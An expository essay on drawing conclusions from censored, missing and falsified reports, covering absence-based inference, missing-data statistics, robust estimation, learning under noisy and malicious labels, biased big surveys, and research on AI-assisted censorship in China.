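The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this use of silence in *Relying on Others* (2010). People often reject a claim because they think, "If that were true, I would have heard about it by now." *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* gives the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She has seen nothing about it in the major newspapers, so she concludes that it isn't true.

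For Goldberg, her belief can count as knowledge if it isn't true merely by luck and five conditions hold:

- some source is disposed to report on such matters
- the source reliably discovers and publishes them
- it has had enough time to do so
- she hasn't come across a report
- she would have come across one if the source had published it

The strength of her argument depends on coverage, the chance that an event would have been reported had it happened. In the outbreak example, coverage is 95% with clean data and 19% when censors remove 80% of reports. A government can reduce coverage by jailing the only reporter in a district, banning the story, delaying it until after an election or blocking the website that carries it. These cases all look the same to readers, who see no report.

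Coverage can also fail without a censor. The same paper describes an imagined case in which Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim rejects the claim because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press* if it were true. In the story the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the news from reaching him. The lack of a newspaper report can therefore be good evidence that a baseball team hasn't moved to another state but poor evidence about how the police behave.

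Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, describe a source as having good coverage when, for a high proportion of claims, it gives a person evidence for the claim if and only if the claim is true. They show that when coverage is good, lacking enough evidence to justify believing a claim is itself enough evidence to justify believing the claim is false. Censorship damages coverage by blocking evidence of events that happened, while disinformation does so by supplying evidence of events that didn't.

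Even an honest press leaves some facts unreported. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives the example of a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees, rather than the accepted 2.5 to 4. Not having heard this elsewhere gives a viewer little reason to dismiss it, because no newspaper would bother to report such a small revision. A lack of coverage is stronger evidence against a claim that would have been big news if true.

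Levy also thinks coverage can survive some censorship. The philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Hrishikesh Joshi argue that laypeople lose their grounds for trusting experts if anyone suppresses even bad objections to expert claims. Levy replies that a layperson can reason that a good objection would have been addressed by now. This works even if social media companies ban the objection, provided that the experts have considered it and news of any change in their opinion would get out. The argument is sound where censors restrict only what the public sees, but it fails if they can also silence the experts. Levy accepts that someone using it to dismiss good objections to bad science might not notice that anything was wrong.

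*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses Bayes' rule to explain when silence is evidence. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small to be seen from Earth. Nobody would have seen it whether or not it existed, so the lack of sightings is not evidence either way. Under total censorship, a lack of outbreak reports would likewise not be evidence of whether an outbreak had occurred.

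They also show that silence from a biased source can count against what the source would like people to believe. In one of their experiments, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question about his government's tax reform. When the question was whether the reform had made the country richer, participants took his silence as a sign that it hadn't. They drew a stronger conclusion if he was the finance minister rather than a junior member of parliament, and if the question came up in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. The explanation is that someone who would like to make a claim but doesn't may be unwilling to lie. A government that faces no penalty for lying would make the claim anyway, so people can infer less from its silence.

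### Data missing at random and not at random

Statisticians treat censored reports as a case of missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the reason data are missing. His main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means that once the analyst accounts for the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself.

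Suppose an agency collects weekly returns from 500 rural and 500 urban clinics. There are outbreaks at 20% of the rural clinics and 10% of the urban ones, or 15% overall. Bad internet connections lose 60% of the rural returns and 10% of the urban ones, regardless of what they contain. The agency receives 200 rural returns, 40 of which report an outbreak, and 450 urban returns, 45 of which do. Pooling them gives 13%, which is too low. But the rates within each group are still right, so the agency can recover the 15% by giving the two groups equal weight.

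Now suppose every connection works, but officials stop 80 of the 100 rural returns that report an outbreak. The agency receives 420 rural returns, 20 of which report an outbreak, and calculates a rate of 4.8% instead of 20%. These data are missing not at random, because a return's content affects whether it arrives. Studying the returns more closely won't reveal the problem, since the agency could have received the same 420 if the true rate were 4.8% and a bad connection had lost 80 returns at random.

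The agency can see that 80 clinics sent nothing. It can't see that a news report was deleted, because the district looks just like one where the press had nothing to report. An announced ban can therefore do less harm than secret censorship. If a government announced a ban on all news from a district, the agency would know it had no data there. It would return to its original estimate of 10% and take the cheap precaution, which costs 4, whereas trusting a lack of reports under secret censorship costs 8.21. If the government tends to impose bans where there is disease, the ban is also evidence of an outbreak.

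For Bayesian inference, Rubin adds that whatever governs the missing data must be "distinct" from the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose that during an epidemic worried callers overload the phone network, and it drops clinics' returns at random. An analyst who ignored the gaps would lose evidence about the size of the epidemic, because the number of missing returns depends on it, even though which clinics are missing reveals nothing about those clinics.

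In *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note that people have used the term inconsistently and not always clearly, and that inference should generally take account of the pattern of missing values as well as the values that remain. This matters for censorship because a censor usually chooses what to remove by its content. An analyst who treats the material removed from an archive as missing at random assumes that, given what survives, its removal did not depend on what it said.

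### Whether a known liar is informative

Readers can sometimes learn something true from a false report if they know how its source lies, but they can't recover a report that has been removed. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who always understates how long he slept because he wants everyone to think he is an insomniac. When he says he slept three hours, a listener who knows his habit learns that he slept longer.

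The same reasoning works for an official whose statements about outbreaks are false nine times out of ten, whether or not there is an outbreak. If he says there is none, the probability of an outbreak rises from 10% to 50%. If he says there is one, it falls to about 1%. If the agency knew that an official always lied, it could learn as much from him as from one it knew always told the truth.

Landes contrasts lying with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, a statement made without concern for the truth. If the friend has no idea how long he slept and says three hours because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about his sleep. If an official tossed a coin to decide whether to announce an outbreak, the announcement would leave the probability of one at 10%. Landes argues that language models produce bullshit in this sense, because they predict likely words without regard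 to whether the result is true. He concludes that people should use them for things within our "epistemic reach", meaning things we could verify for ourselves, such as whether a piece of code works.

His advice is sensible, but a source can be informative without caring about the truth, as a thermometer is. A statement is evidence if the source is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. A language model's statements can meet this condition on subjects where its training text was mostly right. A liar may care a great deal about what people believe and still be uninformative. If an official denies every outbreak, real or not, his denials carry no information.

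Decoding a liar also works only if his habits don't change. Suppose an agency that can act at a cost of 4 does the opposite of what the official's statements suggest, acting when he denies an outbreak and doing nothing when he announces one. This costs it 1.72 per district on average, much less than the 4 it would pay if it ignored him. Then he finds out what the agency is doing and starts telling the truth nine times out of ten. The agency still does nothing when he announces an outbreak, although the probability of one is now 50%, and its average cost rises to 12.28.

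*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes a double bluff of this kind in Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Cao Cao, fleeing after a defeat, must choose between an easy main road and the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him away, takes that road and is caught. In 1944 the Allies instead used a literal falsehood, placing a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

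When a sender and a receiver have opposed interests and the sender can lie without penalty, game theory predicts that the message will carry no information and the receiver will ignore it. This holds in equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best response to the other's. A message that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would do better to make it uninformative. The agency would then lose 4 per district again.

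But as Crawford notes, deception often succeeds in practice. His earlier paper, *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), explains this by allowing for players who reason only a limited number of steps ahead. In some of its leading cases, rational players exploit these weaker reasoners without being fooled themselves. In others, the rational players mix their strategies unpredictably, which protects everyone from exploitation. A system that applies a fixed correction to a source is like one of the weaker reasoners, because an opponent who learns the correction can plan around it.

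A sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can't profit from misleading him completely. Crawford gives the example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who rated shares from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell" and gave no internet share a 4 or 5 between 1999 and 2001. Analysts in his position want investors to do well, but they also want to please the companies they rate. An investor who knew this could have treated even a 3 as a warning. The investor still couldn't have spotted every bad share, because Blodget kept a favourable public rating on LifeMinders while its price fell from $22.69 to below $5 and he disparaged it in private emails.

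Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such a sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that he can reveal more as the two sides' interests get closer. For example, a mayor who wants extra money for his hospital may exaggerate an outbreak, but he also doesn't want the government to quarantine his town for nothing. The agency can't take his case numbers literally, but they may show whether the outbreak is small or large.

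## How much corruption an inference can survive

A familiar argument holds that no system can give reliable answers from unreliable data. Programmers call it "garbage in, garbage out". Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the data are false, and others are missing.
2. The system can't tell which data are false or what the missing data contained.
3. A conclusion can't be more accurate than the data behind it.
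4. So the system's conclusions are unreliable.

Anyone facing fabrication and censorship has to accept the first step. The next two steps are claims about what can be calculated from bad data, and each is true only under some conditions.

### Averages with false reports in them

Suppose 100 clinics each report 10 cases of a disease. The mean and the median (the middle value when the figures are in order) are both 10. If 20 of the clinics instead falsely report 1,000 cases, the mean rises to 208, but the median is still exactly right, even though a fifth of the data are false. If 51 clinics falsely report 1,000, the median is wrong too, because the middle value is then a false one.

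The breakdown point is the smallest contamination rate at which someone can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For a sample of n observations, *Breakdown and Groups* defines it as k/n, where k is the smallest number of observations that, if changed to any values at all, can move the estimate without limit. The mean of case counts from 100 clinics has a breakdown point of 1%, since a single clinic that reports a million cases raises the mean to at least 10,000. The median's breakdown point is 50%. Davies and Gather's *The Breakdown Point* traces the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, and the version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s.

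A high breakdown point doesn't make an estimate good. A program that prints "10" whatever the clinics report has a breakdown point of 100% because false reports can't change its output, but it also ignores accurate ones.

Statisticians often describe corruption with Huber's contamination model, which Loh (2023) writes in *Robust statistics* as F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH. Each report comes from the distribution of honest data, F₀, with probability 1 − ε, and from some other distribution, H, with probability ε, the contamination rate. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the honest mean plus ε times the mean of H. If the honest mean is 10, the mean of H is 1,000 and ε is 20%, the mixture's mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 208. Because H can be any distribution, the error in the mean can be arbitrarily large.

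In the same model, if the 20 clinics each report 14 cases instead of 1,000, the mean moves only to 10.8. Real clinics differ by a few cases, so a report of 14 would not look odd. An opponent must therefore choose between large lies, which someone may notice, and small ones, which have a small effect. A small effect may be enough, for example if the agency sends doctors only when the mean reaches 10.5.

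The median is also less secure when honest clinics' figures differ. Suppose those figures follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. If 20% of all reports are false and very high, the median rises to about 10.6. At 40% it rises to 11.9, and at 49% to 14.1. An opponent who can choose which clinics to corrupt can raise the median further than one who corrupts the same number at random. For example, replacing the 20 lowest of 100 honest figures with very high ones raises it to about 11.

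Several large false figures can also keep a check from detecting any of them. A common rule flags any figure more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Robust estimators*, a textbook chapter, warns that outliers distort both the mean and the standard deviation, so the rule may miss them. If one clinic in 100 reports 1,000 cases and the rest report 10, the false figure is almost ten standard deviations from the mean, so the rule catches it. If 20 clinics report 1,000, the mean is 208 and the standard deviation is 396. The false figures are now two standard deviations from the mean, and the rule flags none of them. Once ten of the 100 clinics report the same false figure, the rule misses them however large the figure is.

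### Random errors and malicious ones

AI systems often learn a rule for sorting cases rather than an average. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. While he trains, his colleagues search every traveller and tell him who was smuggling. They sometimes overlook a hidden stash or blame a traveller for goods someone else put in his luggage. The official can still learn a good rule if his colleagues are wrong less than half the time, even without knowing which of their reports are false.

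He picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, even the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them. But a rule that gets 20% of travellers wrong disagrees with 38%, made up of the true labels in the cases it gets wrong (14% of all labels) and the false labels in the cases it gets right (24%). Given enough travellers, the correct rule will have visibly fewer disagreements.

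The official needs more data when more of the labels are wrong. If 45% are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 45% of them and the bad rule with 47%, which is a much smaller difference to detect. Suppose he is choosing among 1,000 rules, one of them correct, and wants to be 98% sure of getting one that misjudges fewer than 20% of travellers. By Angluin and Laird's argument, about 55 travellers are enough to guarantee this if the labels are perfect, about 3,600 if 30% are wrong, and about 58,000 if 45% are wrong. A conclusion can therefore be far more accurate than the data behind it. With still more travellers, he could bring his own error rate down to 1% even if 30% of the labels were still wrong.

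The result assumes that the official sees a fair sample of travellers and that a good rule is among those he considers. It also ignores computing time, and Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general. Its most important assumption is that each label is wrong independently of the others. Suppose a haulage firm bribes the official's colleagues to clear all its drivers, who make up 5% of travellers. At least 95% of the labels are still true, but the rule that fits them best is that the firm's drivers never smuggle, and further training only reinforces it. Random errors would have partly cancelled out instead of teaching the learner a false rule. Researchers have also tested this difference between random and coherent errors in language models.

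Even random errors can prevent learning if they affect the description of a case instead of its label. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020) describes Goldman and Sloan's 1995 finding that no amount of data is enough to identify a good rule if the error rate in each recorded attribute is unknown and can exceed twice the target error.

Suppose a disease is present exactly when blood test A is positive. Test B gives a different result in 20% of patients, and clerks miscopy 20% of the results of test A. In the file, each test disagrees with the diagnosis for 20% of patients. But the file would look the same if the disease matched test B instead and the clerks had miscopied 20% of that test's results. For the 20% of patients whose true results differ between the tests, a rule that is right in one situation is wrong in the other. Any rule must therefore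 misjudge at least 10% of all patients in one of the two situations. Checking how often the clerks miscopied each test would show which situation is real.

An opponent who chooses the errors can do more harm than random errors can. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that each example has a fixed probability of being chosen by an adversary who knows the correct rule, the population and the state of the learning program, and has unlimited computing power. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below e only if the contamination rate is below e/(1 + e). For a target of 10%, the contamination rate must be below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

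Their proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose the customs official has records of 110 smugglers (90 van drivers, 10 coach passengers and 10 motorcyclists) and 110 innocent travellers (90 car drivers, 10 coach passengers and 10 motorcyclists). In one situation, coach passengers smuggle and motorcyclists don't, and an opponent has planted the records of the smuggling motorcyclists and the innocent coach passengers. In the other, the two groups are swapped. Either way, the opponent planted 20 of the 220 records, or 9.1%. If the official guesses the wrong situation, he will misjudge 10% of real smugglers and 10% of innocent travellers. If he suspects both groups, he will still misjudge 10% of innocent travellers. Ten times as many records would show the same proportions, so more data can't help him.

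Against such an opponent, a conclusion can be less accurate than the data behind it. With 20% of the records malicious, the same formula rules out any guarantee of an error rate below 25%. The clinics' median did much better with 20% of the reports false, partly because a median describes only the middle of the data. A sorting rule also has to be right about small groups, where the opponent can concentrate his effort. Only 9.1% of all the customs records were false, but half of the records about coach passengers and motorcyclists were. A low overall contamination rate therefore gives little assurance about a subject that the opponent cares about.

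The 9.1% limit is a worst case. It assumes that the propagandist knows everything about the system under attack, which few do, and that the learner has to succeed whatever the population of travellers is like. An official who knew from another source how many smugglers travel by coach could tell the two situations apart. The limit also assumes a rule that always gives the same answer in the same case. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, for a finite set of cases, a learner whose rule may decide at random can tolerate a rate close to 2e/(1 + 2e), which is 16.7% for a 10% target. If the official tossed a coin to judge each coach passenger and motorcyclist, he would expect to misjudge 5% of smugglers and 5% of innocent travellers in either situation.

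Staying below the limit doesn't ensure success, however. Kearns and Li show that with a large enough sample, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with the data meets the target error if the contamination rate is below a quarter of that target. For a 10% target, this threshold is 2.5%.

### When most of the data are false

Data can still be informative when half or more of them are false. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) suppose that a share α of the data comes from the population of interest and make no assumption about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen. They show that, for a broad range of problems, an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. They call this list-decodable learning.

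When honest data may be in the minority, no formula can be relied on to give a single correct answer. Suppose 25 clinics report about 10 cases each, 25 report about 30, 25 about 50 and 25 about 70, and the agency knows only that a quarter of the clinics are honest. Any of the four groups could be the honest one. If the agency's formula picked the first group, an opponent could arrange for the honest clinics to be in another, and the reports would look the same. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) makes the general point that if a share α of the data is good, there may be about 1/α separate clusters, each an equally valid answer. The list of candidate answers therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/α.

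The list can stay short because false data either resemble the genuine data, in which case they can't move the estimate far, or differ a lot and form a separate cluster, which becomes another entry on the list. The 20 clinics that reported 14 cases illustrate the first possibility, and those that reported 1,000 illustrate the second.

A cruder method also shows why some list must exist. Suppose three honest reports are enough for a decent estimate. If a quarter of the reports are honest, about one in 64 randomly chosen sets of three contains only honest ones. The agency could draw 300 sets and calculate an estimate from each, with a 99% chance that at least one set contained only honest reports. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm needs a far shorter list.

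To choose from the list, the agency needs a trusted sample. In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few points that someone has checked. They expect the number of checked points needed to choose among m answers to be proportional to log(m), so choosing among 1,000 answers would take only three times as many checks as choosing among 10. In the clinic example, an auditor who counted the patients at one honest clinic and found 11 would have strong evidence for the first group.

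For a single average, the agency could manage without the untrusted data, since a few checked clinics would give a fair estimate on their own. Combining the two sources is more useful when there are many quantities to estimate. Suppose the agency has checked five clinics and wants the average number of cases of each of 1,000 diseases. If figures for each disease vary independently between clinics with a standard deviation of 2, the five clinics' averages will be off by a total distance of about 28 (2 × √(1,000/5)). The best answer on the list would be off by an amount on the order of 2/√α, which is 4 when a quarter of the data is uncorrupted, though the exact figure depends on constants in the algorithm. Five clinics are too few to measure 1,000 diseases well, but they may be enough to show which of four answers is closest.

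The guarantee depends on a known minimum share of honest data and a limit on how widely the honest data vary. If a ministry writes every report, α is zero and there is no guarantee. The checked points must also come from the same population as the honest data. If the ministry decides which clinics the auditor may visit, the results from those clinics could lead the agency to choose the wrong answer from the list. The honest answer also becomes less precise as the honest share shrinks. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* notes that an error proportional to 1/√α is unavoidable under these assumptions, so this error is 2.5 times as large with 4% honest data as with 25%.

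### Bounds on what is missing

Missing data also leave a range of possible answers. The economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate this range without assuming anything about why the data are missing. Suppose 30% of clinics send no return, and 20% of the rest report an outbreak. The clinics reporting outbreaks make up 14% of all clinics (0.7 × 20%). Provided their returns are accurate, the true share could be anywhere from 14%, if no other clinic has an outbreak, to 44%, if every clinic that sent no return has one.

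The width of the range always equals the share of returns that are missing. If 30% are missing, the range is 30 points wide, even with ten times as many clinics. A larger sample only makes the estimates of the range's two ends more precise.

Knowing something about the censor can narrow the range. If officials suppress returns to hide outbreaks, clinics with missing returns are at least as likely to have an outbreak as the others, so the true share is at least 20%. If the agency also has reason to think that clinics with missing returns are at most twice as likely to have one, the share is at most 26% (14% plus 0.3 × 40%). These limits depend on the two assumptions about the missing returns, and the available returns can't confirm either one.

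False returns leave a wider range of possible values than missing ones. Suppose every clinic sends a return and 20% report an outbreak, but up to 30% of the returns may be the opposite of the truth. The true share could be as low as 0%, if every reported outbreak is false, or as high as 50%, if every reported outbreak is real and another 30% of clinics are concealing one. That range is 50 points wide. It would be 30 points wide if 30% of the returns were missing instead, because the agency would at least know which clinics hadn't reported.

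Even a wide range can settle some decisions. If the agency would act whenever more than 10% of clinics had outbreaks, it would act at any value in a range of 14% to 44%. If its threshold were 30%, which falls inside the range, it would need a further rule to decide whether to act.

### Large samples with a small bias

It is tempting to think that a very large dataset makes a few missing voices unimportant. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows how quickly a slight bias in who gets recorded can destroy the value of a large sample. He proves that the error in a sample average is exactly

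r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, and r is the correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured. A random sample of n people would typically miss by about σ/√n. When the two errors are equal, n is about

f/(1 − f) × 1/r²

which is the effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would do equally well.

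Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. From a large election survey, he estimated that r was about −0.005 for people's willingness to say they would vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, had stated their preference with that bias, the effective sample size would have been about 400.

A correlation of 0.005 can bias a survey substantially, and the behaviour behind it would be hard to notice. Suppose half of all voters support a candidate, and 0.95% of his supporters answer a survey compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The survey puts his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. With 2.3 million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of less than 0.1 points, but the actual error is 2.5 points. A censor could produce the same error by removing slightly more of one side's messages, as could supporters who were slightly more afraid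 to answer.

Collecting more data of the same kind is a slow way to fix this. If the survey reached 2% of voters instead of 1%, the effective sample size would only double, to about 800. Halving the correlation would quadruple it, to about 1,600. But the sample can't reveal the correlation because it contains nobody who went unrecorded, so the analyst has to learn it from another source. Meng also assumes that the recorded answers are true, so the formula measures the damage from censorship or silence, and an analyst has to deal with fabricated answers separately.

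Covid-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check large surveys against official counts. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
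|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per survey | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per survey | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, the Delphi–Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10, meaning they estimated the national vaccination rate less accurately than a random sample of ten people would. The two large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising, so a user couldn't rely on the trend either. The 95% confidence intervals from Axios–Ipsos, the ranges that should contain the truth 95% of the time, included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 surveys.

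The differences came largely from how the surveys recruited people. Delphi–Facebook recruited active Facebook users and didn't adjust for education or race, which left people without a college degree underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. The Census survey adjusted for education and race and still overestimated badly, so adjustment alone was not enough. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence also contributed. Neither of the two large surveys asked people which party they supported or adjusted for where in a state they lived.

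The CDC's own figures could be wrong, but if they were off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook error would still have been between 14 and 20 points. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the CDC figure. The study describes biased sampling with no sign that anyone caused it deliberately. Someone who wanted to mislead a health agency could do as much harm by discouraging some groups from answering, and the survey would still have hundreds of thousands of genuine responses.

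### Why copied sources don't count twice

Most of the good results above require independent errors, and copying breaks that condition. Suppose five witnesses are each right 70% of the time about which of two cars caused a crash. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with 25 witnesses it is right 98% of the time. If the others all repeat the first, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many witnesses there are.

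In the earlier bridge example, one report from an honest news site that is right 90% of the time raises the probability of a collapse from 50% to 90%. A second site that checks for itself and agrees raises the probability to 98.8%. But if the second site republishes everything from the first, the probability stays at 90%.

Many sources fall between these extremes. If the second site copies the first 80% of the time and checks for itself otherwise, it will match a true report 98% of the time and a false one 82% of the time. Its agreement raises the probability that the report is true from 90% to only 91.5%. Copying can still be informative if the copier is selective. An editor who republishes 90% of the true stories he receives and 30% of the false ones adds evidence, because he is three times as likely to run a true story as a false one.

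The same loss occurs when sources give numbers and their answers are averaged. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred newspapers are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and adding more newspapers with the same correlation can never raise that number above five.

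Copying also changes what a breakdown point means. The median of 100 clinics' reports withstands 49 false ones, so an opponent who has to corrupt each clinic separately must corrupt at least 50. But if 60 of the clinics get their figures from the same district office, he needs to corrupt only that office. The breakdown point is still 50% of the reports, but it greatly overstates how hard they are to falsify.

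An analyst could count each original source once, though reworded copies are hard to recognise. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two reporters at the same bridge will both give its correct name and length even if neither copied the other. If both say it opened in 1937 when it opened in 1973, one probably copied the other or they both used the same source. A trusted sample is useful here too, because the analyst has to know the true date to spot the mistake.

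## Predictive models when fear and past decisions shape the records

In most of the examples so far, someone corrupted the record of an event after it happened. Records can also mislead because people react to how others use them. An employee who saw a colleague dismissed for complaining won't complain in the next staff survey. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A model that learns from the survey or the bank's files can be wrong about the cases that matter most, even if nobody has altered an entry.

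### How fear changes the data

Suppose a government punishes people for criticising it online and wants a model that finds critical posts. People who see others punished start to weigh the risk of what they write. Those with the most dangerous opinions face the heaviest penalties, so they have the most reason to keep quiet. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) analyses this choice mathematically. It predicts that people under strong surveillance will commonly express only mild dissent, because small infractions are harder to spot and carry a lower expected punishment. It also predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer system monitors internet traffic more closely.

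Other people disguise what they think. The AI Incident Database lists an example from 2018, when Chinese social media blocked the hashtag #MeToo and users switched to the characters for "rice bunny", which sound like "me too". In *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 526 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and described both self-censorship and various ways to get around the censors.

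The model learns only from the posts people still write despite their fear. Suppose that without fear, people would write 600 mildly critical posts and 400 calls to protest a day, and that fear reduces these to 300 and 20. A model trained on the remaining posts learns to catch 90% of the mild criticism but only 20% of the calls to protest, because its training data contain so few of them. On an ordinary day it catches 274 of the 320 posts, or 86%. Then a crisis makes people angry enough to write all 1,000. The model now catches 620, or 62%, and the number it misses rises from 46 to 380. A test on ordinary days would not have revealed this weakness.

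The same gap would affect a system meant to help people. If residents were afraid to blame the government for contaminated water, a health agency's model would have few such complaints to learn from. In Rubin's terms, the complaints would be missing not at random.

### Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this mechanism on the kind of AI that censors use. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reprints the abstract of the first version of his study, *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*. The dilemma is that the more a government represses its citizens, the less useful information their posts contain for training AI.

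According to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang started with 10 million Weibo posts and scored them with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company had used, to approximate real censors' methods. He then examined how well AI censored posts under different amounts of existing censorship and repression. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. He attributes the larger drop to people revealing more of their true preferences in a crisis, so that their posts contain language that was scarce in the model's training data.

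Adding more posts from the censored platform barely improved the model. A larger sample contains more harmless remarks but still few or no examples of what people are afraid to write. Meng's formula similarly implies that collecting more responses does little to correct a biased survey.

Accuracy did improve significantly when Yang added Twitter posts by Chinese-language users discussing similar subjects. These users had less reason to censor themselves, so their posts contained some of the missing language. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) points out the irony that open societies can supply the data that make censorship more efficient. Censored and propagandistic text can also enter the training data of AI built in democracies.

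The Hong Kong activist Law (2026) notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that, in academic simulations, foreign data did not fully offset the bias in domestic data. He also notes that political discussion inside China often differs sharply in style from discussion on Western platforms, and that human reviewers still make the final judgement on ambiguous posts. During the November 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave a text filter no forbidden words to match.

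Yang's experiment covers one country and one task, and the technology has changed since he began it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities now use large language models to automate censorship and enhance surveillance. A model trained on text from around the world may recognise criticism that is rare on Weibo, much as the Twitter posts helped Yang's model. That would reduce the problem he found but not remove it, because training text cannot include code words that people invent after it is collected.

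### How rulers' errors come back to them

Fear also affects the officials who compile the records. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that concentrating information had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, but that AI could make it a decisive advantage. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Spirals of Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that authoritarian governments find it hard to produce good data, because officials manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and that machine learning can't solve this political problem.

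Suppose a government judges county officials by how few complaints they report about a new farming policy, so officials everywhere report few. A model trained on their reports rates the policy as popular and recommends extending it. The government extends it, which gives the next round of officials even more reason to hide complaints, and the model is retrained on their reports. Because all the officials have the same incentive, their reports err in the same direction, and averaging over more counties doesn't cancel the error.

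Democracies also have models that perpetuate bias. Farrell and his co-authors expect the problem to be worse under authoritarian rule, where open criticism has fewer ways to break the feedback loop. A newspaper that interviewed angry farmers would give the government evidence unedited by county officials.

Farrell describes the article's arguments as plausibility claims and credits Yang with supplying quantitative evidence for a very similar one. Yang's study supports the part about citizens who hide their views, but it doesn't directly test whether officials' false reports lead rulers into worse decisions. Rulers also know that people hide things from them. As Farrell notes, they quietly commission opinion polls that only officials see and set up petition systems. They can also compare some official statistics with satellite measurements. The loop is most dangerous to a ruler who has no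 such outside source, or who distrusts it when it contradicts the model.

### False alarms and missed threats

Even with honest records, a government searching for a few opponents among millions of people has to choose between missing real opponents and flagging innocent people. Lowering the risk threshold at which the system flags someone catches more opponents but also more innocent people, which breeds resentment. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, using "calibration" to mean setting that threshold rather than in its usual statistical sense.

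In one example, a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and correctly classifies 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else. It will probably catch nine or all ten of the threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. If the government raises the threshold so that the system flags only one innocent person in 1,000 but catches only six of the threats, false alarms fall to about 1,000, but the government doesn't know about the other four threats.

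The number of false alarms depends on the system's accuracy as well as on how rare the threats are, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms, and about half of those flagged would be real threats. Data good enough to reach that accuracy are hard to get, because the system would have to learn from very few known opponents, who try to look like everyone else and change their habits once they know what attracts attention. The dilemma therefore depends partly on the shortage of informative data that Yang describes.

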